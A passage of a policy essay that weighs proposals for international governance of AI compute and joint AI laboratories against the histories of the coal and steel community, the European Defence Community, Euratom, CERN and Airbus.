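The Paris Peace Forum's shares of world compute (75% American, 15% Chinese, 5% European) are close to those in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The American and Chinese shares also appear in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese numbers in such data are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the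 research group Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate based on customs records. It puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is still growing, with the United States receiving 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

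Suppose an authority has six members with one vote each: the United States, China, the European Union as a single member, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under the original Article 28, a measure needs four votes, including one from a member with at least a fifth of the total. On all of these estimates, only the United States has that much, so it could block any measure even if the other five voted in favour. China could not block a measure alone, and the United States and any three others could bind it. The rule for ties would never apply, because it required the support of two members above the threshold.

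If applied to compute, the treaty's wording would give the United States the veto that it denied to both France and West Germany, while giving China no special standing. China would count as a large producer only if its true share of compute were at least twice the newest estimate.

The six founders dealt with a similar problem in 1956 by lowering the threshold to one sixth, but that would help China only if compute were measured by number of chips. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's chips, just above a sixth. It has only about 10% of the world's computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. By choosing a unit of measurement, the negotiators would in effect decide China's status. If they lowered the threshold below a tenth, China and three other members could bind the United States, which owns seven times as much compute as China. It is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying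 such a treaty.

A stricter reading of Article 28 gives an even stranger result, because the treaty measured what each country produced rather than what it possessed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The only large producer would therefore be Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory.

Under the proposal, a coalition could begin with Europe's largest economies, or even with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. This would not restore the old balance either. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that France and Germany played only marginal roles in AI computing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe's AI data centres to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. France would then have 37% of the capacity, and Norway and Germany 9% each, so only France would pass the one-fifth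 test. A small European group might do better to pool its members' positions in the supply chain, such as the bottleneck in chip production held by the Dutch company ASML. The proposal's author hopes that members could use these combined positions to bargain for access to frontier AI.

### Coal, steel and chips as things to pool

Negotiators can rewrite voting rules more easily than they can overcome the physical differences between coal and chips. Nobody can hide a coal mine, and the High Authority's inspectors could compare its output with the company's books. The largest AI data centres are almost as conspicuous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Outsiders can learn a good deal about such places. Epoch AI, for example, calculated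 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

Single chips are hard to track because they are small, valuable and easy to move. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Other evidence in Epoch AI's study comes from sale contracts and photographs of chips in Chinese markets. A compute organisation would therefore start without a reliable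 count of its members' chips.

Compute can also serve users far from where it is located. Coal had to be transported to the furnace, so whoever controlled the railway or the port could see where it went. A company can rent chips in another country through a cloud service, and for this reason *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a system's location does not determine who uses it. The proposal would therefore monitor use as well as location. This is logical, but it means reading what passes through the world's main data centres, whereas the High Authority never had to find out what buyers intended to do with their steel.

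Chips lose their importance much faster than mines do, so the coal and steel community's timetable, which the author cites as proof that states can act quickly, may be too slow for a compute authority. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would multiply about 27 times over 33 months, the time between the Schuman Declaration and the opening of the coal market. An organisation that took over every AI chip in the world on the day of its declaration, but none made afterwards, would have less than 4% of the total by the time it opened. Growth may be slower in future. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew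 at that rate, the organisation would still have about 8%.

The organisation would therefore have to control new chips and could not simply take over old ones. The proposal is strong on this point. Its author argues that a state could hardly build an advanced chip factory in secret, and that the flow of chips can be verified because manufacturing is so concentrated. The coal and steel community had no such bottleneck, as its mines and mills were spread across six countries.

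Another difficulty is that private companies own most of the chips. They held 40% of AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 1951 treaty avoided this problem by leaving ownership alone. An organisation that moved chips into its own sites could not do that, and would have to buy out or coerce some of the richest companies in history. The author acknowledges that companies would resist but has no detailed plan for dealing with this.

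It is also hard to decide which chips the authority should pool. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI companies. If the authority pooled only those companies' chips, it would probably leave out most of the world's supply, which someone else could use for a frontier model. If it pooled all AI chips, it would be running many ordinary commercial services, and 30% of its members could switch those off too.

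Better algorithms may be the most serious problem. The author estimates that improvements in training let a given amount of compute do about three times as much each year, and that refinements made after training add roughly another factor of three, for a combined gain of nearly tenfold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 next year and about 100 in three years. Blast furnaces also came to need less coal, but never nearly this quickly. In a recent example of the trend, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

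The author's first reply is to lower the compute limit outside the organisation as algorithms improve. That keeps the rule consistent, but in the example above it would extend supervision from a handful of giant sites to every cluster of a hundred chips within three years. The original case for the scheme was that only a few places would need watching. The second reply is that the organisation would have far more compute than anyone outside, so its systems would stay ahead. This makes sense if the danger is that one state will dominate the rest. It is less reassuring if the danger is a model that can help design a pathogen, because that model does not become harmless when a better one exists elsewhere.

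### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, starts from many of the same facts about chips but proposes no pooling. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, companies would keep their data centres, and participating states would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. He models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

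He would introduce it in four phases. In the first, each advanced chip would get its own identity number, and a registry would record every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. The second phase would add a chain of custody, making the last registered holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits to keep the records accurate. In the third, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. One control sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the response, which takes slightly longer if the chip is further away than its owner claims. Another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a valid certificate. Participants would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase.

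The agreement has practical advantages over a pool. It needs active support from only a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already cooperate on export controls. It covers roughly one in 400,000 of the world's chips. Chips also age quickly, which would ruin a fixed pool but helps the agreement. A country cannot stockpile enough to last, so a supplier can keep its leverage by threatening to stop deliveries, without any missiles.

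Belfield describes a possible hardware control that is similar to the off-switch in the forum proposal. Chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it, which he compares to handing out vetoes. The forum proposal lets 30% of members stop a project that is already running, while Belfield's control would let a single party keep it from starting. Requiring unanimous approval is safer if the main fear is a reckless project, but unworkable if one party refuses every run in order to catch up.

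Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling to be relatively small, and that China was years if not decades away from a supply chain of its own. Later estimates count against the first claim, because they suggest that smuggled chips supply a third of China's compute. On Chinese production, he looks closer to right than the forum proposal, which predicts that leverage over China will fade in the coming years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Both schemes also depend on compute remaining the main ingredient of frontier AI, and Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms, or in spreading training across many sites, would make his scheme much less compelling.

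The agreement would do much less to bring rivals together than the coal and steel community did. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, and he considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. China could regain access to advanced chips by accepting verified safeguards, but it would have had no part in writing them. This arrangement is closer to the Ruhr Authority of 1949, in which one group of states decided how much of a vital material another could have. It is fairer in one respect, because the suppliers would accept the same safeguards. But Germany accepted the Ruhr Authority because it was under occupation, whereas China is free to refuse and keep building its own chip industry.

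## Euratom and the European Defence Community

The coal and steel community governed an industry that supplied armies, but it had no authority over armies or weapons. In the 1950s its six members twice tried to apply the same method to areas closer to the military. The European Defence Community would have merged their armies, and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was meant to manage a technology that could produce electricity or bombs. The French parliament stopped the defence community before it began. Euratom started work in 1958 and still exists, but France agreed to it only after securing an exemption for nuclear weapons.

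### The Pleven plan

The Korean War began in June 1950, a month after the Schuman Declaration. The United States wanted West Germany to help defend Western Europe and proposed 12 German divisions. Few French politicians wanted a new German army six years after the German occupation of France had ended, but France was counting on American weapons and money for its own rearmament. The prime minister, René Pleven, responded on 24 October with a plan that Monnet had largely drafted.

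In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (1950), Pleven told the National Assembly that his government had hoped to let people get used to a European community for coal and steel before turning to defence. In effect, the government had been counting on spillover, and the war left no time for it. Pleven now proposed to deal with defence "by the same methods and in the same spirit". Governments would appoint a European defence minister, answerable to them and to a European assembly, to run a common army from a common budget. Each country's soldiers would join "at the level of the smallest possible unit", so that no German force would be large enough to act alone. According to ALCIDE's *The European Defense Community*, Pleven first had in mind 100,000 men, in battalions drawn from several countries.

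Pleven's plan did not offer Germany the equality that had attracted Adenauer to the Schuman Plan. States that already had armies would keep control of any troops they did not put into the common army, but Germany had no army, and Pleven ruled out German divisions and a German defence ministry. German negotiators set about removing these differences.

### The treaty of 1952

The six governments signed the *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952) on 27 May 1952. Its institutions closely followed those of the coal and steel community, with a Council of Ministers, and a Commissariat in place of the High Authority. Like the coal and steel treaty, it was to run for fifty years.

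Members could not keep national armed forces outside the common army, except for purposes such as defending overseas territories, serving in Berlin and Austria, and carrying out UN missions. The treaty banned discrimination between members, but these exceptions would have had very unequal effects. France could have kept a colonial army and navy. Germany had no colonies, so practically all its soldiers would have belonged to the common army.

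Pleven's "smallest possible unit" had become much larger in the treaty. The basic infantry formation had up to 13,000 men in peacetime, all of one nationality, so Germany would have had something very like divisions after all. Governments also kept a veto over many important decisions. The Council had to agree unanimously on the length of military service, changes to the army's organisation and promotions to the highest ranks.

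In wartime, NATO's supreme commander, an American general, would have commanded the army. Even in peacetime, France would have needed his agreement to withdraw troops from it for an emergency in a colony. The United States was the defence community's *outside guarantor*, a state that supplies the security, money or pressure that holds an integration scheme together without being a member of it.

### The vote of 30 August 1954

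By April 1954 West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had approved the treaty, and Italy was waiting for France. But French enthusiasm had faded. The historian Mourlon-Druol points out that Stalin had died in March 1953 and the Korean War had ended that July, so German rearmament seemed less urgent. The elections of June 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the treaty, and weakened the parties that supported it. The treaty also differed from the French proposal. Germany had won its own defence ministry, and a collective executive had replaced the single commissioner, who would presumably have been French.

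*The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* (Deschamps, 1997) lists Britain's absence, French defeats in Indochina and American pressure as further reasons for the rejection. The pressure irritated deputies who did not want to be told what to do. *History of the European dimension of France's nuclear deterrence doctrine* (Mongin, 2023) adds that France rejected the treaty partly because it would have kept the country from freely developing nuclear weapons.

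The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other five governments to make the treaty less supranational. They refused, and he decided not to stake his government on the treaty. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate without a vote on the treaty. Time's *France the assassination* reported that Mendès France and his cabinet abstained, and that one former prime minister protested that deputies had heard neither Pleven nor Schuman. Another former prime minister, Édouard Herriot, had told deputies that the defence community "would mean the end of France", according to the press report *Final Vote*.

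If 28 deputies had switched sides, the motion would have failed. Because the margin was so narrow, several of these causes could have been decisive, and it would be rash to conclude that states never pool their armies. But the negotiators faced a problem that the coal and steel talks had largely avoided. They could not satisfy Germany without alarming France, because the terms that reassured France humiliated Germany. Equal rules for coal had given France access to the Ruhr's output, but equal rules for defence would have given Germany soldiers and taken some away from France.

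Nearly four years passed between Pleven's speech and the vote, long enough for the fear behind the plan to fade. If governments negotiate an AI treaty in alarm after a serious incident, a national parliament could likewise reject it once the alarm has faded.

Fear of Russia and doubts about the United States have since revived interest in the treaty. The four ratifications still stand, and in April 2025 an Italian deputy introduced a bill for Italy to ratify it too. Fabbrini, a law professor, considers it legally possible for France and Italy to bring the treaty into force. ALCIDE (2025) and Verfassungsblog's *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived* (2026) argue for doing so, citing Russian aggression and the uncertain future of the American alliance. Their argument fits the view that fear made the plan attractive in 1950, but the treaty seems poorly suited to addressing doubts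 about Washington, since it gives wartime command to a NATO general.

### German rearmament without a common army

Germany rearmed anyway. In October 1954 the Western allies agreed to admit it to NATO and to a new body, the Western European Union, which included Britain and was intergovernmental. The agreements took effect on 5 May 1955. They barred Germany from developing nuclear weapons but let it have a national army. As Mourlon-Druol notes, Germany gained far more from these agreements than it would have from the treaty France rejected.

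France had proposed the defence community to prevent this outcome, but it could accept it because NATO put German forces under an American-led command and American and British troops stayed in Germany. Deschamps calls the Western European Union a feeble substitute for the defence community, which is fair if the aim was European unity. But together these arrangements made German rearmament tolerable, and no government had to place its army under a supranational body. Rivals may therefore not need to integrate their forces if a stronger ally can reassure them all.

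### How France won its exemption from Euratom

Governments resumed integration at a conference in Messina in 1955, this time focusing on trade and atomic energy. Monnet, who had left the High Authority, promoted Euratom as the way to revive the European project. In *Euratom and France's military plans*, Deschamps describes how France's Atomic Energy Commission at first resisted because it did not want to share its technical lead. Some French commanders opposed any supranational atomic body, since civilian and military nuclear work are very hard to separate.

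France was short of enriched uranium. The United States supplied only small amounts, at a high price and too weakly enriched for weapons. The French commission became more favourable to Euratom when it realised that the other five member states might help pay for power stations and an enrichment plant, which would free French money for the bomb. France had a strong interest in a joint civilian programme, provided that nobody inspected its military programme.

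Germany objected that its own facilities would be open to inspectors while France could cite military secrecy to keep them out, and that German contributions would indirectly help French weapons research. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, suggested that members make no nuclear weapons for several years, but France interpreted this so narrowly that it would have changed little. The Suez crisis of 1956 then humiliated France diplomatically and convinced its leaders that they needed the bomb as soon as possible. In January 1957 Adenauer gave way because he was determined to get the common market, which the six were negotiating at the same time. He might well have held out if the trade treaty had not been at stake.

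### The supply agency and ownership on paper

The *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, signed in Rome on 25 March 1957, seems more radical in places than the coal and steel treaty. It created a supply agency, controlled by a five-member Commission, with first claim on all ores and nuclear fuels produced in the Community. Only the agency could sign supply contracts, whether the material came from inside or outside the Community. It had to treat all users equally, and in a shortage it would divide supplies in proportion to their orders.

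There were large exceptions, however. If the agency could not fill an order in reasonable time, or could do so only at an excessive price, the Commission could let the buyer deal directly with foreign suppliers for a year at a time. Companies that produced plutonium or enriched uranium could keep what they needed for their own use. Uranium proved plentiful, and buyers and sellers came to negotiate their own contracts, which the agency then signed. Members had prepared to share out a scarce material, as Monnet had done with coal, but in both cases the scarcity did not last.

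Euratom also owned all *special fissionable material*, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas the coal and steel community had never owned any coal. But the treaty gave whoever lawfully held the material "the widest rights" to use and consume it, so Euratom's ownership had little practical effect.

Suppose a company's reactor produces plutonium worth $1 million. The plutonium immediately becomes Community property, and the company receives a $1 million credit in a special account. If the company keeps the plutonium for its own reactors, the plutonium stays where it is, and an equal debit cancels the credit. If the plutonium later loses value, the company bears the loss. The company therefore has most of an owner's rights and all of the financial risk, although the Community holds the title.

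The Community had some real control. The company needed the agency's permission to stockpile plutonium and could not export it. The Commission could make it deposit any surplus in a supervised store and could take material as a penalty. But these powers came from the rules on supply and inspection, and they could have worked almost as well without common ownership.

Even the formal rule of Community ownership did not cover military material. The Community owned only material subject to safeguards, and safeguards could not cover material that a state was specially preparing for defence or had placed in a military establishment. The Community therefore could neither own nor safeguard plutonium for a French bomb. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still contains both the ownership rule and the defence exemption.

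### Why national programmes prevailed

Euratom had its own research centre at Ispra in Italy, where, according to CVCE, international teams worked together very well on a reactor cooled by an organic liquid. But for fast reactors, Euratom joined the French commission's work at Cadarache, and elsewhere it signed contracts with national laboratories, adding to programmes that governments already ran.

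The treaty made this hard to change. It left reactors and laboratories with their existing owners. The Council had to approve every joint research programme unanimously, and none could run for more than five years. Any government could therefore hold out for projects that suited its own industry. Each large member also hoped to have a successful national company in the power station business, so a joint design would have forced some of them to give up the company they favoured.

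Governments also kept military cooperation out of Euratom, the supranational body they had just created, even when they considered working together on nuclear weapons. In November 1957, eight months after the Rome signing, the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret agreement on nuclear cooperation. Charles de Gaulle ended it after he came to power in 1958, and France tested its first bomb alone in 1960.

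### Inspection and radiation protection

Euratom's inspection system has lasted much better. Companies had to describe their nuclear plants to the Commission and keep records of all their material. Inspectors could visit at any time and had access to every relevant place, document and person. A government could send an official with them, provided this did not delay them. If anyone refused entry, the president of the Court of Justice had three days to rule on a warrant. In an emergency, the Commission could order the inspection itself and ask for the court's approval afterwards.

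The Commission could also punish companies that broke the rules by issuing a warning, withdrawing aid, placing the company under outside management for up to four months or removing its nuclear material. If a government failed to stop a violation, the Commission could take the government directly to the Court. The IAEA has no comparable powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect and report, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot act directly.

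Euratom's inspectors, however, checked only that nobody had diverted material from the use its holder had declared. The Euratom Treaty barred them from discriminating between uses and did not forbid nuclear weapons. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required most Euratom members to accept IAEA safeguards, Euratom's inspectors continued their work alongside the agency's.

Common rules on radiation protection also lasted. The Community adopted its first basic standards for workers and the public in 1959 and has revised them several times since.

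These functions probably survived because they did not force governments to favour one country over another. A joint reactor meant work for one country's engineers at the expense of another's, but all six could keep the same records and apply the same dose limits. Each also gained from its neighbours' compliance, because radiation crosses borders and foreign suppliers wanted assurance about where their uranium went. The treaty made the Commission responsible for honouring promises to those suppliers, the most important of which was the United States. Inspection also survived because it did not cover the French weapons programme, an exemption without which there would have been no treaty.

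### Whether AI resembles coal in 1950 or the atom in 1957

No one writing about AI appears to have proposed Euratom or the European Defence Community as a model, so the comparison below is untested, and specialists may find faults in it.

Like coal, AI can be used in nearly every industry, is produced mostly by private companies, and has mostly civilian uses. Coal and steel strengthened armies mainly by strengthening the whole economy, so France and Germany could share control of them without opening any secret programme. Some of AI's military value also comes through the wider economy.

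Nuclear technology differed from coal because France was about to build a weapon that it thought would determine its rank in the world. France accepted common rules for everything else. The United States and China are likely to take the same position if they expect frontier AI to give them a decisive advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design. For these two states, AI is closer to nuclear technology in 1957 than to coal. Coal may still be the better comparison for middle powers, most of which have no leading military AI programme to protect.

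But middle powers may prefer national programmes too. A May 2026 article in Lawfare advises European states to develop "AI latency", a national ability to adapt leading open models without competing at the frontier. France might build on the company Mistral, Germany on its Sovereign Tech Agency and Britain on its AI Security Institute. This would be much cheaper than a frontier laboratory, and a government could start without waiting for its neighbours. Each country would also have its own institution to defend if anyone later proposed a joint one, as France had with its atomic commission in the 1950s.

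If the great powers did agree to inspections, they would almost certainly demand an exemption for defence, and it would be harder to define than Euratom's. Plutonium needs special processing before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors who track civilian stocks can see how much leaves them. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can find them in an enemy's without special processing, and a data centre can switch from commercial to military work in minutes. If the exemption depended on purpose, a government could close any site to inspectors by calling its work military.

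It would be better to exempt particular places. Governments could list their military data centres and keep inspectors out, but let them count the chips that go in. Rivals would then know roughly how much compute was outside the system. They would still not know which models were running there. Plutonium accounts work because material that goes to one place is missing from another, but someone can copy a model from an inspected site to a closed one without removing the original.

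Common ownership of advanced chips would be a poor substitute for control over them. Euratom's accounts suggest that very little would change if a treaty made an international body the legal owner of all such chips but left them in company data centres as a compromise with their present owners. The forum proposal for a compute organisation is more realistic on this point, because it would move the chips to sites that the organisation controls.

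Inspection is the part of Euratom most worth copying, but writers disagree about whether it can work for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection depends on physical things inspectors can count and measure, such as centrifuges and traces of fissile material, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Belfield proposes monitoring compute instead, which is physical. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes nuclear methods such a system might borrow, including seals, cameras and a running account of all nuclear material in a country. It also warns that companies might capture the regulator.

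Belfield's answer is sound but incomplete, since chips limit how large a training run can be, but counting them does not show what the resulting model can do. Euratom's practice of checking declared uses could help a little. A company would declare the size and purpose of a training run, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the company's records and electricity use. They could catch a false declaration without first agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous.

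The nearest equivalent to radiation protection would be common rules for testing models, containing them during training and reporting accidents. Like dose limits, these rules would not require governments to decide whose company should lead. Governments would also share an interest in them, because an AI system that escaped in one country could do damage in others. They could adopt such rules first, while they still disagree about military AI, but the rules would leave out the systems that rivals have most reason to fear.

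## CERN and Airbus as models for joint AI development

Euratom's joint reactor research lost out to national programmes, but European governments did better with CERN and Airbus. CERN became the world's leading particle-physics laboratory, and Airbus became Boeing's equal in airliners. People who want several countries to build AI together usually cite one or the other. Both are easier to copy than the coal and steel community because their members gave up little. No member of CERN had to close its own laboratories, and the governments behind Airbus could keep supporting other aircraft.

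### How CERN works

Twelve states signed CERN's convention in July 1953, including neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia as well as Britain, France, Italy and West Germany. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that the project was motivated by the loss of Europe's best scientists to the United States and the inability of any European country to rival the superpowers alone. Americans encouraged the project. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories at a UNESCO conference in June 1950, the same month that six governments began negotiating over coal and steel.

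West Germany joined CERN as a full founding member only eight years after the war, when the Allies still restricted nuclear research on German soil. Its neighbours could accept this because CERN studied the basic structure of matter, which has no obvious use in weapons. Under its convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A government that distrusted Germany therefore needed no inspectors to find out what German physicists were doing there, because it could read their papers and had its own physicists at the laboratory.

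Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds. States pay according to their national income. At first Britain and France each paid about 24% of the budget and West Germany about 18%, so three countries with a quarter of the votes covered nearly two-thirds of the costs. The coal and steel treaty gave its largest producers extra weight, but CERN's largest contributors accepted equal votes, probably because the council could only make decisions about physics and an outvoted government did not risk losing a steelworks. A government could also leave after the first seven years, as Yugoslavia did in 1961.

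CERN is good evidence that recent enemies can run a laboratory together, but it never brought together the main rivals of its time. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own institute at Dubna in 1956, and Britain and France developed nuclear weapons in national programmes over which CERN had no control. CERN's focus on pure science did not fully protect cooperation from war either. It let its agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

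### How Airbus differs

Airbus is a company that has to sell aircraft. In the late 1960s Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the market, and Europe's national manufacturers were each too small to compete. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes how France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled money and expertise in a consortium. Governments helped pay for development and committed to buying aircraft. Over time each country specialised, with France making the avionics and assembling the aircraft, Germany building fuselages, Britain wings and Spain tail sections.

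Sharing the work in this way kept governments interested, because each could point to factories and jobs at home. It also allowed the project to survive a government's withdrawal. The British government pulled out in 1969 and Britain did not rejoin as a partner until 1979, but a British company went on making the wings. The other governments carried on, much as the six had done when Britain declined to join the coal and steel talks.

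CERN shares its discoveries with everyone, whereas Airbus competes with Boeing for sales. The United States complained for decades that European subsidies to Airbus were unfair, but it could not stop the project because the partners needed nothing from Washington except permission to buy American parts, such as the General Electric engines on the first Airbus, the A300. The partners also needed patience, because Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

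### The plan for a CERN for AI

The most detailed plan for copying CERN comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes one research centre for the staff and one to five sites for the computers. It keeps the number of sites low because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly at high speed. Dividing the machines among all the participating countries would make training much less efficient.

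Juijn and colleagues estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Buildings and cooling would take another €6.5 billion, the links between chips €5 billion, and 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each, €4.5 billion. Energy and other running costs bring the total to €31.5 billion, or more than €10 billion a year. That is about three-quarters of what the EU spends annually on Horizon Europe, its research programme. Juijn and colleagues think it unrealistic to take the money out of the existing EU budget, and suggest joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or a fund to which the Commission, governments and companies contribute.

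The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. One programme might try to build systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and another might study what happens inside existing models. EU countries would be the core members, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join later.

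The planners follow CERN in concentrating people and equipment, but they would keep some of the research secret. Most of it would be open, while a more secure tier would hold any model that passed a set threshold of danger, along with some defensive work on cybersecurity and intelligence gathering. Governments would have to meet strict security standards to see the research in this tier. These precautions make sense for AI, but openness was a large part of why countries with reasons to distrust each other accepted CERN. If a CERN for AI had a closed tier, its members would have to trust whoever ran that tier, and they would argue about who could have access.

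The plan is also least detailed on governance, where CERN's example would be most useful. Juijn and colleagues leave for a later publication how governments would be represented, who would appoint the leaders and what legal form the laboratory would take.

### The Commission's CERN and the researchers' objection

At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, von der Leyen said that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens reply that thousands of European researchers had been calling for one for nearly ten years. Their main complaint is that the Commission then described two of its programmes, the AI gigafactories and AI for Science, as akin to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories are a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science is largely a collection of research grants.

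CAIRNE identifies six features that made CERN succeed:

- An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
- It takes only public money and is independent of industry, of any single government and of bodies such as the Commission.
- Each member appoints both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
- Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
- Its people and equipment are in one place.
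- Scientists come from all the member states and later go home with what they have learned.

Hoos and Irgens find no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's projects. This is partly a dispute about terminology, and Europe could need supercomputers whether or not they resemble CERN. But the name matters if governments come to believe they have already built a CERN-like laboratory, because a gigafactory supplies only computing power and someone still has to decide how to use it.

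Even the gigafactories are at an early stage. The EU opened its call for seven of them on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed and that the chips would be American. The €30 billion total is close to what Juijn and colleagues wanted for a single institution. Seven sites would exceed their maximum of five, and different bidders would presumably run them for different customers.

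### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission later announced plans for something closer to a laboratory, due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a non-profit with public and private backers, which the founders promised would be the best funded of its kind in the world. It would do research that companies find too risky and hand over the results once private investors were willing to take them on. CFG welcomed the plan but urged the founders to move away from decisions by consensus, which had slowed earlier European ventures.

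On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). EFAI is probably the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name, launched most of a year late, since both have the same non-profit form and the same three original backers. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

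EFAI starts with a little over €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), also for five years, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Juijn and colleagues wanted 400,000 chips and about €30 billion. EFAI would have about 3% of each, although the gap in computing power depends on which chips the countries supply.

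By CAIRNE's standards, EFAI resembles CERN by half at best. Its founders promise a dedicated laboratory and open science, which is more than the gigafactories offer. But most of the starting money is private, while CERN takes no private money. The commitments last five years, and the founders intend to use an EDIC, a form of consortium under EU law, whereas CERN has its own treaty. EFAI could still do useful research, but governments can abandon it more easily than CERN, and a few companies could change its direction by withdrawing their money.

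The founders also have a competitive motive. They speak of technological sovereignty and keeping talented people in Europe. A day after the launch, Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that a separate alliance at the same summit aimed to "win the AI race".

### The plan for an Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues doubt that CERN is the right model for anyone who wants to compete. In their comparison of national strategies, they mark down research consortia, including the CERN for AI proposals, because these have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital. They say that public laboratories in Europe and Asia produce models on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but hardly anyone uses these models. Supporting a national company has not solved the problem either. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 80%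 of the world market for consumer chatbots, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France.

One proposal is for a Public AI Company owned by a group of middle powers. Each country would contribute at least one organisation, such as a private company (France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere) or a public laboratory (Japan's RIKEN). The central company would handle *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It would also share out computing power and sell a single product under a single brand. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft they did not build.

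The plan is to start small. By its estimate, ten people could make a first product in three months, using existing open models and about 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $150,000. Two laboratories would be enough to begin with, and four would be better than twenty. The plan also calls for agreeing in advance on how to close the company if it fails. One attraction of starting small is that governments could find out whether their laboratories work well together before spending billions. But a cheap adaptation of someone else's model would reveal little about whether the partners could build a frontier model. The company seems to have remained a proposal, and EFAI, as a non-profit laboratory, is not a version of it.

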